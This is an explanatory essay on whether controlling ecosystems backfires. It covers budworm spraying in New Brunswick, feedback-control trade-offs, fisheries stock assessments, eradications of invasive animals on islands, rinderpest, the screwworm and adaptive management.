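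A budworm outbreak normally ends when the insects kill the mature trees, which lowers r and lets birds regain control in the young forest that follows. Spraying interrupts this by keeping the trees alive, much as putting out fires leaves fuel in place. If it kills enough budworms to save the trees but not enough to end the outbreak, insects and foliage can both stay fairly abundant, which Ludwig and colleagues called "perpetual outbreak". This would happen even if the spray harmed no birds, so it differs from the Volterra principle, in which spraying helps a pest by killing its predators.

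In this model, the danger comes from mature foliage, and steady insect numbers matter only because they let the foliage mature. Loggers could also keep r low by cutting the fir before it matured, and budworms would then stay rare even with no outbreak to reset the forest.

### Forty years of spraying in New Brunswick

New Brunswick began spraying in 1952 because its pulp mills needed spruce and fir every year, and the budworm could kill most of the supply at once. By 1993, planes had sprayed 97 per cent of the province's 6.2 million hectares of forest at least once, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Q&A* (2023). Mitchell and Roberts's *A Case Study of the Use of Fenitrothion in New Brunswick* (1984) reports that an average of 17 per cent of the forest was sprayed each year.

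Spraying, mainly with DDT, worked well at first. The affected area shrank from about 2.5 million hectares in 1956 to 160,000 in 1962. The province then moved to less persistent insecticides, and by 1973 the outbreak had spread to most of the province. Mitchell and Roberts thought the outbreak could now last indefinitely, since moths could leave stripped stands for ones that spraying had kept green. Better firefighting had also favoured balsam fir, the budworm's preferred food.

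This looks much like the model's perpetual outbreak, but it is hard to tell what the spraying contributed. Mitchell and Roberts found no correlation in the 1970s between the amount of insecticide and the damage in later years. That is weak evidence that spraying failed, because planes sprayed where budworms were numerous. Gray and MacKinnon report in *Historical spruce budworm defoliation records adjusted for insecticide protection in New Brunswick* that spraying significantly reduced the loss of foliage.

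Spraying probably did not backfire in the strict sense. Mitchell and Roberts estimate that New Brunswick lost about as much wood as a single uncontrolled epidemic would have destroyed, but over many years, so the mills could keep running. But the DDT sprays severely damaged the Atlantic salmon industry, and their replacement, fenitrothion, could wipe out a fruit crop by killing pollinators.

The outbreak also ended by itself, which is a problem for a model in which it is perpetual. Budworm numbers in New Brunswick crashed in the early 1990s, and the spraying campaign stopped in 1993.

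### Do budworms really have two stable states?

If spruce budworm populations have two stable levels, their numbers should stay near the low one for decades and then jump. They seem to do this on an ordinary graph, but Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues explain in *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm (Lepidoptera: Tortricidae) Population Ecology* (2016) that such graphs hide large proportional changes when numbers are small. On a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same height, the population rises or falls steadily with no long pause at either level.

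The entomologist T. Royama proposed a different explanation in the 1980s. Budworms have many parasites, whose numbers follow theirs after a delay. When budworms become scarce, the parasites slowly decline too, which lets the budworms recover until the parasites catch up and end the outbreak. In his account, an outbreak doesn't need a mature forest to start or a dying one to end. If he is right, spraying saved foliage but did little to shorten or prolong the outbreak, and the crash of the 1990s was part of the normal cycle.

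Survey data supported much of this. Royama (1984), in *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm Choristoneura Fumiferana*, found that the evidence was against outbreaks starting in one place and spreading as moths flew off. Royama, MacKinnon and colleagues (2005), in *Analysis of Spruce Budworm Outbreak Cycles in New Brunswick, Canada, Since 1952*, found that populations across the province tended to rise and fall together, and that regional differences were random and not due to forest type. This shared timing would be hard to explain if it depended on the maturity of each forest. Ludwig and colleagues' model produces outbreaks about 40 years apart, as in reality, but in one version they chose the trees' growth rate to give that result.

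Royama's theory has problems too. From 1992 to 2015, researchers in Quebec put budworm larvae in forests that had few or no wild ones. Parasites kept killing a very large share of these larvae as the next outbreak approached, although more should have survived if parasites had declined between outbreaks. Females at low densities also have trouble finding mates, so a sparse population may stay sparse until moths arrive from elsewhere. This is a kind of threshold, but a different one from that in the 1978 model. Pureswaran and colleagues conclude that no theory is right in every detail. They found almost no field data on how a sparse population begins to rise, and no experiments that tested the rival predictions.

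Since 2014, New Brunswick has sprayed small patches where budworms are starting to increase, before an outbreak develops. This strategy makes most sense if there is a threshold. If populations everywhere were rising together, as Royama thought, moths from the surrounding forest would soon refill the treated patches. Yet the University of New Brunswick reported about 500 hectares of damaged forest in the province in 2018, compared with more than 2.5 million in the adjacent part of Quebec. WSHU (2025), an American public radio station, reported that the programme had kept budworms below the outbreak threshold for about a decade, although moths kept arriving from Quebec.

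This is one of the better examples of successful control in ecology, but Quebec is an imperfect comparison because the outbreak began there in 2006 and might have been slow to reach New Brunswick anyway. A decade is also short for an insect whose outbreaks come 35 to 40 years apart. If the 1978 model is right, the forest is still maturing, and the province may have to spray more and more to get the same result. The area treated each year would help show whether this is happening. It was 220,000 hectares in 2018, and managers planned to treat only about 10,000 in 2019.

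Abbott, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and slow advances toward a deeper integration of theory and empiricism*, found 476 papers that cited the budworm model, and researchers have applied similar equations to plankton, fish and tumour cells. The model is a clear demonstration that a slow change can remove a stable state without warning, but it is much weaker evidence that spraying made New Brunswick's forest fragile.

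### Smoothing a lake, a fishery and a pasture

In the budworm model, managers cause trouble by preserving the foliage. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) asked more generally whether smoothing out short-term ups and downs can be dangerous in itself. They took existing models of a lake, a fishery and a pasture, each with a threshold between a good state and a bad one, and compared runs in which a manager smoothed the variation over two to four years with runs in which nobody did.

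The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Its water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre flows in each year, and turns green with algae above 1.84 grams. In the model, a sewage works operator adjusted the discharge to offset recent shocks. This reduced swings in water quality that lasted less than about six years but enlarged slower ones. The lake then spent less time clear and turned green at lower levels of pollution.

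Slow swings are more dangerous than fast ones because their effects add up. Suppose a lake receives one tonne more phosphorus than usual in some years and one tonne less in others. If high and low years alternate, the lake never holds more than one extra tonne, but five high years in a row can add five, less whatever flows out. The second pattern looks steadier because most years resemble the one before, but it is more likely to push the lake over a threshold.

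In the fishery model, the stock collapsed at a lower rate of fishing when the manager smoothed either the environmental shocks or the catch. Smoothing the shocks is unrealistic, since nobody can control the weather at sea. Smoothing the catch also raised its average slightly, so heavier fishing may explain part of the damage in that case.

Overgrazing by cattle could turn the pasture into woodland. When the manager cleared woody plants in a way that kept the amount of grass steady from year to year, it took fewer cattle to make the grass collapse. When the manager instead reduced the slow swings and accepted larger short-term ones, grass stayed plentiful at every number of cattle that Carpenter and colleagues tried. Both strategies controlled the pasture, so the result concerns which kind of variation to remove.

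All three models had thresholds built in, so they cannot show how often real ecosystems have them. Without a threshold, slower swings might be only a nuisance. Carpenter and colleagues also describe harms their simulations did not test. For example, an ecosystem's fluctuations often grow as it nears a threshold, and a manager who smooths them out loses that warning. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2015), where Carpenter worked, added that none of this means people should stop managing natural resources.

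### Why damping one disturbance can amplify another

Carpenter and colleagues compare their findings to a theorem that the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945, when he was working on amplifiers at Bell Labs. It applies to feedback control, in which a controller measures how far a system has strayed from its target and pushes it back. The sensitivity, S, is the size of the system's swings with the controller divided by their size without it. An S of 0.5 means that the controller halves the swings, and an S of 2 means that it doubles them. S depends on how fast the disturbance goes up and down, which is its frequency, ω. For a system that is stable without control, Bode's integral is:

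∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where the controller damps disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the negative and positive parts must cancel out. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises it elsewhere.

Delay is the usual reason. Suppose a manager measures the error once a year and corrects half of it the following year:

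error this year = disturbance this year − ½ × error last year

If the disturbance is +3 every year, the error settles at 2, a third less than it would be without the manager. But if the disturbance alternates between +3 and −3, the error swings between +6 and −6, because each correction arrives a year late, when the disturbance has changed direction, and adds to it.

The more a controller damps some disturbances, the more it must amplify others. With yearly decisions, the fastest possible swing takes two years, so the range of frequencies is limited. A controller that halves disturbances over half of that range must double them, on average, over the rest. If it halves them over only a tenth of the range, it only has to amplify the rest by an average of 8 per cent.

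The theorem assumes that the system responds in proportion to each push, that its rules don't change, and that the controller has little effect on very fast disturbances. Ecosystems with thresholds violate the first assumption, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no equally complete theory exists for them. The theorem also covers only corrections made after measuring an error. A city that stops sewage from entering a lake, or a rancher who sells cattle because a forecast predicts drought, can reduce disturbances without this tradeoff.

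Control can do more good than harm even where the theorem holds, because some disturbances are much more common than others. Suppose steady pushes account for 100 units of variance in the example above and alternating ones for only 1. A manager who corrects half of each error quadruples the variance from the alternating pushes but still cuts the total from 101 units to about 48. It makes sense to shift a system's sensitivity toward shocks that are rare or do little damage. For an ecosystem near a threshold, that probably means accepting more variation from year to year in return for less over decades.

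For a system that is unstable without control, the integral is greater than zero, so the controller must amplify disturbances more than it damps them. For example, a broom balanced on one hand is very sensitive to some disturbances, but it would fall at once if the person stopped balancing it.

### Designs that fit only the expected shocks

In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle described another trade-off, which they called highly optimized tolerance. In their main example, a forester plants trees on a grid where sparks fall more often in some places than in others. When a spark hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it, so the forester leaves gaps as firebreaks. The layout that saves the most timber on average has small blocks of trees where sparks are common and large blocks where they are rare. This layout loses very little to fires in the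 places where they are expected, but a spark elsewhere can destroy a large block.

In a made-up example, a forester has 40 kilometres of firebreak to divide between two districts, and the number of hectares a fire burns is 12,000 divided by the kilometres of firebreak in its district. If 90 per cent of fires start in the north, putting 30 kilometres there and 10 in the south minimises the average area burned, at 480 hectares per fire, compared with 600 for an even split. If the pattern reverses and 90 per cent of fires start in the south, the same 30/10 split loses an average of 1,120 hectares per fire, while the even split still loses 600.

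The result assumes that resources are limited and that the designer trusts one estimate of where shocks will come from. The optimised design is still better as long as more than three-quarters of fires start in the north. A designer who doubts the estimate can choose something closer to an even split. In 2002, Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer showed that disasters become much rarer when the designer is averse to large losses. So the fragility comes from tuning a design too closely to one forecast, and a forest that nobody controlled could also burn badly.

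Holling and Sundstrom similarly write that pursuing growth and efficiency alone can lead systems into "fragile rigidities". Carpenter and colleagues give two examples from irrigation. In the Goulburn–Broken catchment in Australia, farming became well suited to the usual swings in markets and weather, but irrigation made the groundwater salty and brought the region close to a threshold. In Pumpa, Nepal, the rice growers' system coped well with familiar changes in water supply but was vulnerable to long-term changes in climate.

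In 1956 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), explained that a controller can hold a result steady only if it has enough different responses to match the variety of disturbances it faces. He called this the law of requisite variety. Suppose a manager faces 12 kinds of trouble and has three remedies. If each kind of trouble leads to a different result under any given remedy, the manager can't reduce the number of possible results below four.

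The law matters less when many disturbances have the same effect. A house with thick walls needs a less elaborate heating system, because most changes in the weather make no difference indoors. Where the law applies, it is an argument against relying on one method, such as a single insecticide or a rule to put out every fire. Holling's example of mammals, which regulate their temperature with five overlapping mechanisms, fits it well. The law requires variety in the controller's responses, though people sometimes cite it as if it required the forest or fishery to vary. A manager can satisfy it by gaining more means of control or by accepting a wider range of results.

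### Experiments on steadier ecosystems

A direct test would hold some ecosystems steady, leave matching ones alone, and then expose all of them to the same severe shock. Carpenter and colleagues present three simulations but no such experiment, and budworm researchers have not done one either. There is no agreed count of such tests elsewhere, partly because biologists have studied related questions under many different names, but several studies come close to this design.

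Grazing trials offer the most relevant evidence on Holling's claim that constant grazing removes the grasses that survive drought. In 2008, David Briske and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared continuous grazing with rotational grazing, in which ranchers move cattle between fields so that each field is grazed in bursts and then rested. Plants grew at least as much under continuous grazing in 20 of 23 experiments. This is evidence against the idea that steady grazing generally ruins pasture. However, the experiments mostly measured production, and Holling's claim was about what happens in a later drought.

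A field experiment on Mediterranean seashores gave further evidence that variation can help. Lisandro Benedetti-Cecchi and colleagues (2006) exposed communities of algae and small animals to the air, changing both the average intensity of the stress and how regularly it came. More intense stress reduced the diversity of species when it came at regular intervals, but much less when it came irregularly. Barnacles, however, did worse when intense stress came irregularly.

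Corals provide some evidence that past variation prepares living things for a shock. In American Samoa, Thomas Oliver and Stephen Palumbi (2011) took corals from two neighbouring pools and heated them in tanks. Corals from the pool with larger daily temperature swings survived better. But the corals had not been assigned to the pools at random, so it may be that only hardier corals could live in the more variable pool. The study also measured the survival of individual corals rather than of whole reefs, which can lose resilience for other reasons, such as overfishing or pollution.

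## Does control usually backfire, or are the failures better remembered?

Strict backfires appear to be uncommon in records that cover many cases rather than a few famous ones. Most attempts to clear invasive animals from islands succeed, and closely managed fish stocks are on average in better shape than neglected ones. Campaigns against rinderpest, a cattle disease, and the screwworm, a flesh-eating fly, worked for decades, although the screwworm returned to the United States in 2026. The share of all control efforts that backfire is unknown, because nobody has a list of every forest, fishery and pest that people have tried to control.

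### The selection problem

The famous case studies cannot show how often control backfires, because writers chose most of them for having ended badly. If 50 of 1,000 control programmes backfired, and ecologists wrote about half of those but only 2 per cent of the rest, the literature would contain 25 accounts of backfires and 19 of other outcomes. Backfires would make up 57 per cent of the literature but only 5 per cent of the programmes.

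Choosing cases by how they ended can also create false evidence about why they ended that way. Researchers looking back at Atlantic cod found that the stock had fluctuated in a distinctive way in the decade before it collapsed, as theory predicts for a system nearing a threshold. But they had picked the cod because it collapsed, and *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* concludes that this choice may partly explain the pattern. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations in unchanging conditions and often found the same warning signs when they looked only at the ones that collapsed by chance.

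Most of the famous cases also lack a comparison with land or water that nobody controlled. This matters because managers tend to intervene where something is already going wrong, as New Brunswick did when it sprayed the forests that had the most budworms.

Some biases make control look more successful than it is. Agencies publicise their successes, and a policy that looks successful today may fail later, as German spruce planting did after about a century. We don't know how large these biases are, so we can't assume they cancel out the ones that make control look worse.

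Even among the well-known failures, few are backfires in the strict sense:

| Case | Result for the intended aim | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| DDT on Californian citrus | Backfire: some pests multiplied | |
| Fire suppression in dry western forests | Less land burned for decades, then more severe fires | |
| Northern cod quotas | Shortfall | |
| Cane toads in Queensland | No measurable gain in sugar | Poisoned predators |
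| Rosy wolfsnails on Pacific islands | No demonstrated control | Extinct tree snails |
| Budworm spraying in New Brunswick | Mills kept running | Damage to salmon |
| German spruce | Good first crop, disputed decline | Villagers lost fodder and fuel |

The citrus spraying is the only clear backfire in the table. Fire suppression is probably one if the aim was to prevent severe fires, and the toads may be one.

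### Fish stocks under heavy management

Fisheries provide a better sample, because scientists assess hundreds of stocks in similar ways whether or not they are in trouble. Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, collected these assessments for stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, the stocks were growing and had reached the sizes managers were aiming for. Regions with less developed management caught fish at three times the rate and had half the abundance.

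The timing also suggests that management helped. According to Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020), fishing pressure on these stocks rose until the mid-1990s and then fell, and the fish began to recover. The United States tightened its fishing law in 1996, Japan introduced catch limits based on stock assessments in 1997, and the European Union reformed its policy in 2002. Of the stocks that an earlier analysis classed as overfished in 2009, 78 per cent had improved. Some would probably have improved anyway, since a stock at an unusually low point is more likely to rise than fall.

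The recovery is good evidence that strict control of people can help an ecosystem. But it does not refute Holling and Meffe, because these reforms, like Canada's cod quotas, limited catches and did not try to hold the ecosystem steady.

The recovery is also less certain than Hilborn and colleagues suggest. In *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) calculated the global average in ten reasonable ways, such as weighting all stocks equally or giving large stocks more weight. Six of the ten showed that stocks had recovered on average. Up to 48 per cent of individual stocks were still below their target size. A few large stocks in good condition can raise the global average while many small ones stay depleted.

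The assessments may also be wrong, as they were for northern cod. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, examined 230 stocks and compared each older estimate of the amount of fish with the latest estimate for the same year. The older assessments overstated the stocks, relative to their historical peaks, by an average of 11.5 per cent. The error was much larger for depleted stocks. After 14 years of hindsight, the estimates for collapsed stocks had halved, while those for healthy stocks had risen by 23 per cent.

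Edgar and colleagues also found "phantom recoveries". If each assessment overestimates a stock's size only in the most recent years, a stock that is not growing will appear to be recovering. The next assessment removes that upturn and adds a new one at the end. Managers could see a recovery in every report while the stock stayed depleted. After adjusting for the bias, Edgar and colleagues estimated that 24 of the 230 stocks had collapsed, 85 per cent more than the 13 in the official assessments.

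Froese and Pauly (2024) supported these findings in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, but other fishery scientists objected. According to Saving Seafood (2024), Steven Cadrin called the findings "invalid", partly because the latest assessment may be as wrong as the earlier ones. Hilborn replied that many managers already correct for past errors, and that the bigger problem is that nobody assesses half of the world's stocks.

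Cadrin's objection does not refute the average bias. If the errors were random, later assessments should raise the estimates about as often as they lower them, but they lowered the estimates for 66 per cent of stocks. The objection is stronger against the contrast between depleted and healthy stocks, because Edgar and colleagues used the latest assessment to classify the stocks. Suppose a stock is really at 45 per cent of its peak and the latest assessment mistakenly puts it at 35 per cent. The stock then counts as overfished, and an older, correct estimate looks too high. Errors in the other direction would make the older estimates for healthy stocks look too low. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified stocks by their condition five years earlier, but they took that condition from the same latest assessment.

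The newest global figures come from the UN's FAO, which counts many stocks that lack a full scientific assessment. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that 62.4 per cent of 2,665 stocks were fished sustainably, down from 64.5 per cent in the previous report. Part of the fall reflects a change in FAO's methods, according to *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026) from the MSC, which certifies sustainable fisheries. Sustainable stocks supplied 72.6 per cent of the assessed catch by weight, because governments manage the large and valuable stocks best. Regions differ widely, with 89.3 per cent of stocks fished sustainably in the north-east Pacific and 45.7 per cent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea (MSC 2026).

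Manuel Barange, who heads FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that "the biggest problem is insufficient management of fisheries". The figures mostly support this, but not every collapse is a failure of management. *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* measures productivity as the yearly change in a stock's weight plus that year's catch. When productivity drops suddenly, a quota that was safe one year can be too high the next. But heavy fishing may cause some of these drops, and the weights come from the same kind of models that Edgar and colleagues criticise.

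### Clearing invasive animals from islands

Rats, cats and other animals that people brought to islands have driven many native birds and reptiles extinct. In 2022 Dena Spatz and colleagues compiled records of more than a century of attempts to remove such animals. They counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands, and 88 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Some failures have probably gone unreported, but the true success rate would have to be far lower for most attempts to have failed.

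Success in that count means the invasive animal was gone, not that native wildlife recovered. In 2016, Holly Jones and colleagues looked at recovery and found 236 native species that benefited from removals of invasive mammals and seven that suffered. People are more likely to publish that a rare bird benefited than that a common one suffered, so the real ratio of benefit to harm may be lower.

Failed attempts at control usually fall short of their goal rather than make the problem worse. In 2021 a British-led team dropped poison bait on Gough Island in the South Atlantic, where mice eat albatross chicks alive. Some mice survived and the population recovered. The birds didn't get the protection the team had hoped for, but mice had already been killing them before the attempt.

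Removing an animal can backfire if it was keeping down a more harmful one. Conservationists cleared cats from New Zealand's Little Barrier Island by 1980, partly to protect seabirds that nest in burrows. Matt Rayner and colleagues reported in 2007 that Cook's petrels raised fewer chicks in the higher part of the island once the cats were gone, because rats ate more of the eggs and young. After conservationists removed the rats in 2004, the petrels bred better than they had when both predators were present.

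### Macquarie Island

The most disputed removal took place on Macquarie Island, an Australian territory of about 128 square kilometres between Tasmania and Antarctica. Sealers brought cats there in the early nineteenth century and rabbits in the 1870s. By the late 1970s more than 100,000 rabbits were stripping the slopes of vegetation. Managers began releasing myxoma virus, which is deadly to rabbits, in 1978, and the population fell below 20,000 in the following decade. The cats were still killing seabirds in large numbers, so rangers began a campaign against them in 1985 and killed the last one in 2000.

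The rabbit population then rose above 100,000 again. Dana Bergstrom and colleagues compared satellite images from 2000 and 2007 and estimated that vegetation had changed across nearly 40 per cent of the island, with moderate or severe change on almost half of that area. In a 2009 paper, they blamed the removal of the cats, which had been eating rabbits. Newspapers around the world retold the story as a warning about meddling with nature.

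John Dowding and colleagues disputed this explanation the same year. The rabbits had been just as numerous in the 1970s, when the island had many cats, so cats alone had not controlled them. The virus had caused the big decline, and Dowding and colleagues argued that its waning effect could explain much of the recovery. Bergstrom and colleagues replied that the cats had still mattered.

Both could be right, because a predator that can't reduce a large rabbit population may still help hold down one that disease has made small. The evidence cannot separate the two causes, since the cats disappeared while the virus was losing its effect and there was no identical island where cats remained. Even if Bergstrom and colleagues are right, removing the cats did not clearly backfire. Rangers wanted to save seabirds, and grey petrels began to breed on Macquarie Island again after about a century's absence.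 The stripped vegetation was a severe side effect, though it also harmed some seabird nesting sites.

Australia responded with more control, which Holling and Meffe would have expected to make matters worse. Managers planned to remove rabbits, rats and mice together at a cost of about A$25 million. In early 2011 they released another rabbit virus so that there would be fewer poisoned carcasses for birds to eat. Helicopters then spread poison bait over the whole island, and hunters with dogs tracked the few surviving rabbits down. The bait still killed more than 2,000 seabirds. In 2014, after two years of searching found no survivors, the government declared the island free of all three pests. The vegetation has since recovered over much of the island.

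### Rinderpest and the screwworm

Rinderpest, a viral disease related to measles, killed 80 to 90 per cent of the cattle in many parts of Africa in the 1890s and caused widespread famine. A vaccine developed around 1960 gave cattle lifelong protection. African governments ran a mass vaccination campaign from 1962 to 1976 that reduced the disease to a few remote areas. They then let vaccination and surveillance lapse, and rinderpest spread across the continent again in the early 1980s.

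The second attempt to eradicate rinderpest succeeded. Scientists developed a vaccine that could survive for weeks without refrigeration, and herders trained as animal health workers took it to places that government vets seldom reached. The last known case occurred in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011. The ecological effects were large but mostly welcome. After vaccination stopped cattle from infecting wildlife, the Serengeti's wildebeest increased from about 250,000 in the early 1960s to over a million by the late 1970s. They ate grass that would otherwise have burned, so there were fewer fires and more trees.

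The New World screwworm lays its eggs in the wounds of cattle and other warm-blooded animals, and its larvae eat the living flesh. Edward Knipling, an American entomologist, proposed releasing large numbers of males sterilised by radiation. A female usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male has no offspring. His argument amounts to this equation:

N(t+1) = g × N(t) × N(t)/(N(t) + S)

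N(t) is the number of wild flies in a generation, S is the number of sterile flies released, and g is how many times over the wild flies would multiply without any releases. The last fraction is the chance that a wild female meets a fertile male, if sterile males compete equally well. Suppose g is 5 and a factory releases 9 million sterile flies in each generation:

| Generation | Starting with 1 million wild flies | Starting with 2.5 million wild flies |
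|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 2.7 million |
| 2 | 132,000 | 3.2 million |
| 3 | 9,500 | 4.1 million |
| 4 | 50 | 6.4 million |

The threshold is S/(g − 1), which is 2.25 million wild flies here. Each release works better than the last when the wild population is below this threshold, because the ratio of sterile to wild males keeps rising. The same releases cannot stop a population above the threshold from growing. A campaign therefore needs far more sterile flies to end an outbreak than to keep a cleared area free of wild ones.

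Releasing sterile screwworm flies eliminated the species from the island of Curaçao in 1954 and from the south-eastern United States by the end of that decade. Setbacks followed, including about 95,000 American cases in 1972, but the country's last established populations disappeared in the early 1980s. The campaign pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America. By 2006 it had reached eastern Panama, where planes released sterile flies every week to stop fertile ones from spreading north from South America. This barrier cost about $15 million a year, a small fraction of what it saved ranchers.

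The barrier failed in the 2020s. Cases in Panama rose from a few dozen a year to more than 6,000 in 2023, and the fly reached Mexico in late 2024. Illegal cattle movements probably helped it spread, and disruption to the programme during the Covid pandemic may also have contributed. A Mexican factory that could produce about 500 million sterile flies a week had closed in 2012, leaving one in Panama that could normally produce at most about 100 million. That had been enough to maintain the barrier across a narrow strip of land, but it was not enough to clear Central America again.

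US officials confirmed in early June 2026 that the New World screwworm fly had reached South Texas (Scripps News, *Screwworm fly detected in Texas decades after cattle threat was largely eradicated*, 2026). Texas had eight cases by June 12 (Vasquez, *Here's where things stand with New World screwworm in Texas*, 2026). Later that month, politicians of both parties agreed that the country was producing far too few sterile flies (Birenbaum, *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas*, 2026). By November 12, there had been 128 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (Kite, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations across Texas*, 2026). The fly was still spreading at the end of November, and sterile flies were still scarce (Davies, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest as shortage of sterile flies complicates*, 2026).

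The screwworm's return does not mean that control backfired, since ranchers had about four decades almost free of the pest and 128 cases are very few compared with the number in 1972. But the history fits the institutional half of Holling and Meffe's account well. Success made spare capacity look wasteful, and many ranchers had never needed to check every wound for larvae. Nothing suggests that the ecosystem itself became fragile. Rinderpest needs little further effort because the virus no longer exists outside laboratories, but the screwworm still thrives in South America, so the barrier must hold every year.

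### Would less central control work better?

*In complexity we trust* (Salliou and Stritih, 2023) applies an argument from economics to ecosystem management. In the socialist calculation debate, which began in the 1920s, socialist economists held that a central planner could find the right prices by trial and error. Friedrich Hayek and other liberal economists answered that no planner could gather and use what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own circumstances. Salliou and Stritih argue that ecosystem managers face the same problem. They recommend making decisions at the smallest workable scale and often intervening less, for example by letting tropical forests regrow instead of planting trees.

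Critics replied in the same journal that leaving decisions to local owners often makes landscapes more uniform. Farmers who face the same prices tend to plant the same crops, as with eucalyptus in Portugal and maize and soybeans in the American Midwest. The critics also pointed out that more complex ecosystems are not always more stable, and that problems such as climate change cannot be solved at a local scale. Salliou and Stritih answered that they had never called for an end to planning and that they accepted the need for global coordination on climate. They still thought governments often do harm, and cited large tree-planting programmes in India that failed to increase forest cover.

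After this exchange, the two sides disagree less about whether to plan than about who should bear the burden of proof. The analogy is also incomplete, because a distant buyer can learn from prices that copper is scarce, but a fishing crew can't learn from them how many cod will be left for everyone else. Fish stocks without effective management are this field's closest equivalent to a hands-off approach, and they tend to do worse. Salliou and Stritih acknowledge that Hayek accepted that markets need regulation to protect such shared goods.

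The evidence on regrowing forests has a selection problem too. Salliou and Stritih cite a study that found natural regrowth more successful than planting. But in 2018 Leighton Reid and colleagues pointed out that researchers usually study natural regrowth in places where a forest has already come back, while people often plant trees where it has not.

### What separates the successes from the failures

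Two of the five conditions that Holling, Meffe and Cox associated with failure, a very narrow target and reliance mainly on one method, do not distinguish these cases well. The campaigns against rinderpest and the screwworm each met both. The condition that fits best is that an agency stops monitoring or lets its capacity shrink. Rinderpest returned after surveillance lapsed in the 1970s, and the screwworm returned when only one factory was left producing sterile flies.

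The successful methods were also selective. A vaccine protects cattle without harming anything else, and a sterile screwworm can mate only with other screwworms. DDT and cane toads, by contrast, affected many species. Poison bait on an island is an exception, but managers use it only once, so bird populations can recover from the losses.

Control is more likely to succeed when managers can tell quickly and reliably whether the method is working. An infested calf is easy to recognise, and dogs can search an island for rabbits. But errors in fish stock estimates may take a decade to correct, which is why Edgar and colleagues want managers to set lower quotas than those calculated from the models.

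The successes also mostly removed an introduced species or reduced how much people harvested. Rats had not been part of the islands' ecosystems for long, whereas the mild fires that people suppressed had shaped ponderosa forests for centuries. The screwworm is an exception, because it is native to the Americas and its removal did no known ecological harm. Where several introduced species have lived together for a long time, as on Macquarie and Little Barrier, it is safer to plan for all of them before removing one.

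Most of these conditions cost money. A contributor to FAO's 2025 review credited successful fisheries with strong institutions, monitoring and precaution, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Historic FAO report offers clearest ever picture of global marine fish stocks* (2025). Barange told Mongabay that setting up such management for low-value stocks like Senegal's sardinella would be "financially crippling". Some of the difference between success and failure may therefore reflect which fish, cattle and islands people can afford to manage.

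## Does adaptive management do better?

Nobody has shown that adaptive management generally gets better results than ordinary management, mainly because agencies rarely carry it out in full. Two of the best-known programmes, for duck hunting in North America and for floods below Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, have run for about 30 years. Managers changed their plans because of what they learned from both. But duck managers have hardly varied the length of the hunting season, and the dam's managers have only one river to work with, so neither programme is the careful experiment the method's inventors intended.

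### Policies as experiments

Holling and Sundstrom recall that Holling chose the word "adaptive" on a flight home from a workshop in Venezuela in the early 1970s. He was passing over Managua, where an earthquake had recently struck, and had just read that survivors got more help from their extended families than from the city's formal services. He and his colleagues later held workshops in which scientists and officials built a computer model of a forest or fishery together. When participants disagreed about how something worked, they put each version into the model. They dropped the question if the choice made no difference to the outcome, and otherwise made it a research priority.

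Holling's 1978 book *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* introduced the term "adaptive management". Carl Walters, who later reviewed the northern cod assessments, worked out the methods. In *Adaptive management of renewable resources* (1986), he concluded that "deliberately experimental policies" should be a basic part of managing fish, wildlife and forests.

In adaptive management, managers agree on goals with the people affected, and scientists write down rival models of how the ecosystem works. Managers then choose a policy, and each model predicts what will happen. They monitor the result, give more weight to the models that predicted it well, revise the policy and start again.

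Trial and error lacks the rival predictions, so it is easy to learn the wrong lesson. Agencies usually step in after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be better whatever they do. In *Appraising Adaptive Management*, Lee (1999) calls the false conclusions people draw from such recoveries "superstitious learning". Lee, who had tried to use adaptive management while working as a decision-maker, thought experiments were probably the only way to root out these errors.

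### How much is it worth to know?

Experiments cost money, so managers need to know what the answer is worth. Suppose they have two equally likely models of a fish stock and can choose a cautious harvest or a bold one. The average yields per season are:

| | If the stock is productive | If the stock is fragile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious harvest | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bold harvest | 16 | 2 | 9 |
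| Best choice with perfect knowledge | 16 | 10 | 13 |

Managers who don't know which model is right should fish cautiously, because the expected return is 10 a season, compared with 9 for the alternative. If they knew which model was right, they could expect 13. Knowing is therefore worth up to 3 a season, a figure economists call the expected value of perfect information. Research that costs more than this cannot pay for itself.

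Cautious fishing will never reveal the answer, since both models predict a yield of 10. A bold season would help, although one season can't settle the matter because the weather also affects the catch. Suppose a bold season brings in more than 8 with a probability of 80 per cent if the stock is productive and 20 per cent if it is fragile. The managers try one and catch more than 8. Bayes' theorem then gives the new probability that the stock is productive:

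(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A bold harvest now has an expected yield of 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 2 = 13.2, so the managers should keep fishing boldly. A poor catch would have lowered the probability to 0.2, and they would have returned to cautious fishing, which yields 10. The two results are equally likely before the trial, so the managers can expect an average yield of 11.6 in later seasons. The trial lowers the expected yield by 1 in the first season and raises it by 1.6 in every later season.

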